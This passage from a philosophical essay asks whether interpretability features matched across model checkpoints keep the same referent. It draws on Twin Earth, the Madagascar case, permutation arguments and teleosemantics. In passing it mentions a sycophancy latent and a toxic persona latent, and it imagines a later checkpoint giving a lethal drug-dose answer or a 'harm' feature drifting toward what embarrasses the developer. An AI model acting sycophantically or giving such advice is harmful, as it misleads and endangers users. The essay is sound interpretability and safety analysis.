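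The argument also assumes that the feature refers to something. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, questions this for some well-known latents. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a model can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy. The latent may reflect a disposition without representing anything. The same could be true of GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. If a latent doesn't represent anything, it has no referent to compare across checkpoints, though we can still ask whether its effects are the same.

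### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for the third step is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth case, from *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975). *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells it for AI researchers. Twin Earth is like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and behaves exactly like water. Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet, and speakers on both have the same beliefs about the stuff they call "water", but the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. When chemists later discover the formula, they learn what the word has always referred to, without changing its meaning.

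Now suppose that people on the two planets write the same texts, word for word, and each group trains a language model on them in the same way. The two models have identical weights, so any matching method would pair their water features perfectly. But if the features inherit their referents from the texts, they refer to different liquids.

The same thing could happen to a single model over time. Suppose a street drug called "blue" contains one opioid when people write the early checkpoint's training data. Suppliers then switch to a stronger opioid, and nobody who writes about blue has noticed yet. Developers train the later checkpoint on new text that reads like the old text, and the feature for blue keeps its direction, firing pattern and effects. But the people writing the new text are using the stronger opioid, so the feature arguably now refers to that drug. If the later checkpoint repeats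 the earlier one's answer about a safe dose, a user who follows it could die.

Chalmers considers Twin Earth as an objection to interpretability and offers three replies. Researchers could include facts about the environment in their evidence, although they may not know which facts matter. They could restrict themselves to narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends only on what is inside the system. Or they could use facts about the environment where they have them and otherwise rely on descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

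The second reply suits matching best. Both checkpoints might represent blue as "the drug that people here call blue", and a match would be evidence that this description had stayed the same. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many interpretability purposes. Knowing the narrow content would help predict what the model writes about blue, but would not show whether the advice was safe.

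Unlike water, harm may also have no hidden chemical nature for the word to pick out. In *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991), Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet where people use "good" and "wrong" to guide action as we do, but apply the words in response to different properties. They thought that we and the people there would be disagreeing about what is wrong, not talking about different things. If so, a shared role in guiding action may matter more for moral terms than for "water", and a match that includes effects on behavior would be better evidence that a moral feature still refers to the same thing than that a chemical one does. But whether a dose of blue is harmful still depends on what is in it.

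Another objection is that the argument would seem to stop us from knowing that a friend means the same thing by "water" as last year. We usually do know this, because the substance our friend calls water hasn't changed. The argument shows that a match can't guarantee the same reference, but a match can still be good evidence of it when the history and environment are stable. However, developers deliberately change part of this background between checkpoints by introducing new data, graders and rewards.

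### The Madagascar case

On the gradualist view, a feature's referent might pass unchanged from each checkpoint to the next. The causal theory of names is similar. In Saul Kripke's version, people first attach a name to a thing, and each later speaker learns the name from someone else and intends to use it in the same way.

Gareth Evans gave a counterexample in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973). "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard a form of it at second hand, misunderstood, and applied it to the island. The chain of speakers was unbroken, and each of them, including Polo, meant to use the name as the previous ones had, yet it now refers to the island.

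Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Once most of that information came from the island, the name referred to the island. Kripke responded that the name's widespread present use for the island overrides its older history. On either account, a name doesn't necessarily keep its referent when one speaker inherits it from another.

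A harm feature could have a similar history. In pretraining, the feature might develop mainly from texts about people getting hurt. Suppose graders then penalize answers that would embarrass the developer as well as answers that would hurt someone. Also suppose each new checkpoint helps grade the answers used to train the next. After enough rounds, embarrassing answers could have supplied most of the information that shaped the feature. No single update would have replaced harm with embarrassment, and there might be no exact point where the referent changed.

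This is a bigger problem for the gradualist than for matching. People who used "Madagascar" for the mainland would presumably have denied that the island was Madagascar, so asking them about the island would have revealed a difference from later speakers, though testing them only on remarks like "Ships from Madagascar bring ivory" might not have. The Madagascar case is also less worrying when something keeps tying the feature to its old referent, as the reward for real diamonds does in Turner's story.

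### Can structure alone fix reference?

History may matter less if the relations between a model's features mirror relations in the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reviews some evidence of such mirroring. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, GPT-3 saw examples of color words paired with RGB codes (numbers that specify a color on a screen) and could then give good codes for other color words. The relations between its color words seem to resemble those between the colors.

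W. V. Quine in the 1960s, and Putnam in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), argued that structure of this kind can't single out one set of referents. For example, a world might contain three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, where Cal poisoned Ann and there were no other poisonings. On the ordinary interpretation, each name refers to its bearer and "poisoned" is true only of the pair (Cal, Ann). A second interpretation shifts every referent by one, so that "Ann" refers to Ben, "Ben" refers to Cal, "Cal" refers to Ann, and "poisoned" is true only of the pair (Ann, Ben). On both interpretations, "Cal poisoned Ann" is true and "Ben poisoned Cal" is false.

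The same construction works for any permutation π of the objects in the world. If a name referred to *x*, let it refer to π(*x*), and let each relation hold between π(*x*) and π(*y*) exactly when the original relation held between *x* and *y*. Every sentence then keeps its truth value, and every valid inference remains valid. An early checkpoint could have the ordinary referents and a later one the permuted referents, and the two would still accept the same sentences, so they would match perfectly.

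Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that structure-preserving mappings are trivially easy to find, so if mirroring were enough for reference, almost anything could represent almost anything else. Another experiment they describe illustrates this. Patel and Pavlick gave models examples of direction words in small text grids, and GPT-3 could apply other direction words correctly even in rotated grids. The relations between the words fit the rotated grids as well as the upright ones, so the examples seem to have determined which way was north.

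One reply to Quine and Putnam is that causation rules out the permuted interpretation, because the texts about Ann came from people who had met Ann, not Ben. Putnam answered that a permutation can reinterpret the word "cause" too. His critics replied that the causal connection itself has to hold, however we describe it. David Lewis later argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that this makes them better referents. For example, being poisoned is more natural than being one place along from someone who was poisoned.

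Both replies rely on something besides the structure of the model's representations, so they support the third step of the main argument. If neither works, the harm feature may never have had a definite referent, in which case a match would have no referent to preserve.

### Information, use and error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides a model into an upstream part, which turns an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*), and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. On Harding's account, activations represent a property *Z* if they carry information about *Z*, the model uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent *Z*. Many philosophers treat these three conditions as important to representation.

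To illustrate the third condition, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word.

Comparing firing patterns tests whether a feature carries the same information at two checkpoints, and removal experiments test whether the model uses it the same way. Neither shows what would count as an error. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone can't explain why the reach is wrong. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise argues that a system can have high mutual information with something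 (a strong statistical dependence) without representing it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition. It argues that misrepresentation shouldn't be a criterion for diagnosing representation, because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. If that is right, matching comes closer to testing everything that makes a feature a representation, though it could still leave open what the feature represents.

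The inputs that activate a latent can suggest a different referent from its effects on the model's output. Chalmers notes that a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet also fires on other bridges, although strengthening it makes the model's output return constantly to the Golden Gate Bridge. The inputs suggest that the latent might refer to a certain kind of bridge, and the effects suggest a single bridge. A match between checkpoints could preserve both patterns, but we would still need a theory of reference to decide which interpretation is right.

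### Conceptual role

On conceptual-role theories, a representation's content depends on how it interacts with other representations and which inferences the system draws from it. These theories give the most support to the claim that a matched feature keeps its content. They are most plausible for words like "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the relations between "and" and other expressions may be enough to give it its full meaning. If a feature for "and" played the same part in reasoning at both checkpoints, its meaning would not have changed.

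The role of a harm feature is much harder to measure. It might include links to features for injury, blame and consent as well as an effect on refusal, and a removal test that counts refusals measures only that effect. Researchers would also have to decide which links matter. If all of them do, a model changes its concept of harm when it learns that a certain mushroom is poisonous. Counting only the central links avoids this, but philosophers don't agree on how to identify them.

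The standard objection is Twin Earth, where the two words for water have the same role but different referents. A defender could reply that role determines only narrow content, or could combine role with a causal connection to the world. Chalmers reports that theories increasingly combine information and use, since information works better for perception and use for abstract concepts such as democracy. On a combined theory, a match in role would be evidence that one component of meaning had survived.

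### Causal history

According to causal-historical theories, a word's referent depends mainly on where the word came from. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, whose only substantial belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

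Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words might refer because the text it receives has a history connecting it to people and things, whether or not the model has access to that history. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense.

One reason for doubt is that belonging to a speech community might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "elm" to "tree". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that connections between words are just what language models learn. A harder objection, from *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, is that many expressions have several possible meanings, a speaker's intentions determine which one is correct, and language models lack the necessary attitudes. If this is right, a model's outputs don't refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen respond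 that children can refer without thinking explicitly about reference or speech communities. At most, reference might require an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have one.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about words and would have to be extended to cover internal features. If it is, a match is evidence that the later checkpoint kept an inherited feature instead of building a new one from new text. But the training data are better evidence, because they show where the words came from. Mandelkern and Linzen also acknowledge that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate. For example, toxicologists, lawyers and content moderators may use "harm" differently, and developers who change the mix of sources could change whose use of the word the model inherits.

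### Selected function

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its function. For example, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because evolution selected them for carrying information about edges. The main attraction of these theories is that they explain how a representation can be wrong. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. Their alarm state still represents a predator, even if it is usually wrong.

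Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to language models. They require that a state carry information about the world through a causal connection, and that a history of learning or selection give the state its function. Text can provide the connection indirectly. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others. A language model adds one more link to that causal chain.

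On one view, next-token prediction mainly gives a model the function of predicting text, while fine-tuning with human feedback can add functions that concern the world. If graders reward truthful answers, for example, the model succeeds only when its answers fit the facts.

A harm feature could therefore come to refer to something different even if its firing pattern and effects stayed the same. In pretraining, its function might be to track how people write about harm. If fine-tuning then preserves the feature because it helps the model avoid causing harm, its function might become tracking harm itself. Developers would presumably welcome that change, but a match would not reveal it. On this theory, a match is good evidence that the feature still refers to the same thing only if training has kept reinforcing the feature for the same reason.

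That reason can be hard to identify. Graders reward answers they believe are true, which may be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a norm of truthfulness makes success depend on the facts. But if the graders share a misconception, the reward favors a feature that tracks the misconception, and it is unclear why that feature's function should be to track the truth. The same problem would arise for harm if graders consistently confused it with rudeness.

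Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough to ground a model's representations. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because this helps it predict the next move. They also raise the possibility that a model's representations are partly or wholly "alien", meaning they don't match human concepts. The label "harm" could then be wrong at both checkpoints, even if the match showed that the feature's content hadn't changed.

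One reader objects in the comments that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers to guide successful behavior, so the theory may set too low a standard. Chalmers would accept that consequence, at least for a thermostat, which he thinks plausibly represents the temperature without having a mind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference to the world is the relevant kind of grounding, but says the grounding problem is still unsolved.

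*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. For someone tracking a value feature, this grounding would at least determine which of the feature's responses were mistakes.

### Interpretation

On interpretationist theories, a system's states have whatever meanings the best overall interpretation of the system assigns to them. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed this approach for people. An interpreter applies a principle of charity, which in Davidson's version means assuming that the other person's beliefs are mostly true, at least about obvious matters such as whether it is raining.

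Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapt some of these ideas to language models. They propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right where researchers know the answer and expect the model to know it too.
- **Coherence.** It treats logically related statements consistently and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
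- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** It guides what the model does.

Matching is most informative when it covers the whole system. If a truth feature meets all four requirements at both checkpoints and relates to other features in the same way, the best interpretation of the early model is probably also the best interpretation of the later one. A match for a single latent is much weaker evidence, because a change elsewhere in the model could change that latent's best interpretation.

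Accuracy is also limited as a test because researchers can measure it only on statements whose truth is settled, and on those statements other properties coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being "true and believed by most Westerners" and being true and easy to verify online. A truth feature could match at two checkpoints because at both it tracks what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a set of truth probes on common facts and found that accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, even after some training on other negations.

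Researchers can test a model for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should not represent both claims as true. However, many properties besides truth are coherent in this way, including truth in some other possible world.

An interpretationist could reply to the main argument that if two referents fit all the evidence equally well, there is no further fact about which one the feature refers to. This reply narrows the gap between matching and reference but doesn't close it, because the evidence includes the system's surroundings, which an interpreter needs to know about to tell, for example, whether it is raining.

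### When features fail to match

A failed match doesn't show that the referent has changed, either. Ancient astronomers called Venus by one name when they saw it in the morning and another when they saw it in the evening. If Luke learns that Peano is famous for his axioms of arithmetic and did not prove arithmetic incomplete, he will still be thinking about Peano, even though nearly everything he associates with the name will have changed.

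Features can also fail to match without a meaningful change in the model. A general harm feature might split into narrower ones that together cover the same things. Or the dictionaries may differ, as Paulo and Belrose's did for an unchanged model.

Whether a change in firing pattern is a change of reference can also depend on the theory. Suppose a harm feature stops firing on polite requests for poison. Its meaning may have narrowed on a conceptual-role theory, while on a teleosemantic theory it may still refer to harm and its failure to fire may be an error. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, so knowing that the feature still refers to harm would not be reassuring by itself. The firing pattern and its effects matter more than reference for predicting which requests the model will refuse.

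Matching can measure whether features in two checkpoints respond to the same inputs and have the same effect on behavior. Suppose two checkpoints' harm features agree on 10,000 messages, and removing each feature from its own checkpoint changes refusals of those messages in the same way. This is good evidence that the later model distinguishes harmful from harmless messages in that set as the earlier one did, and that the distinction still affects its refusals as before.
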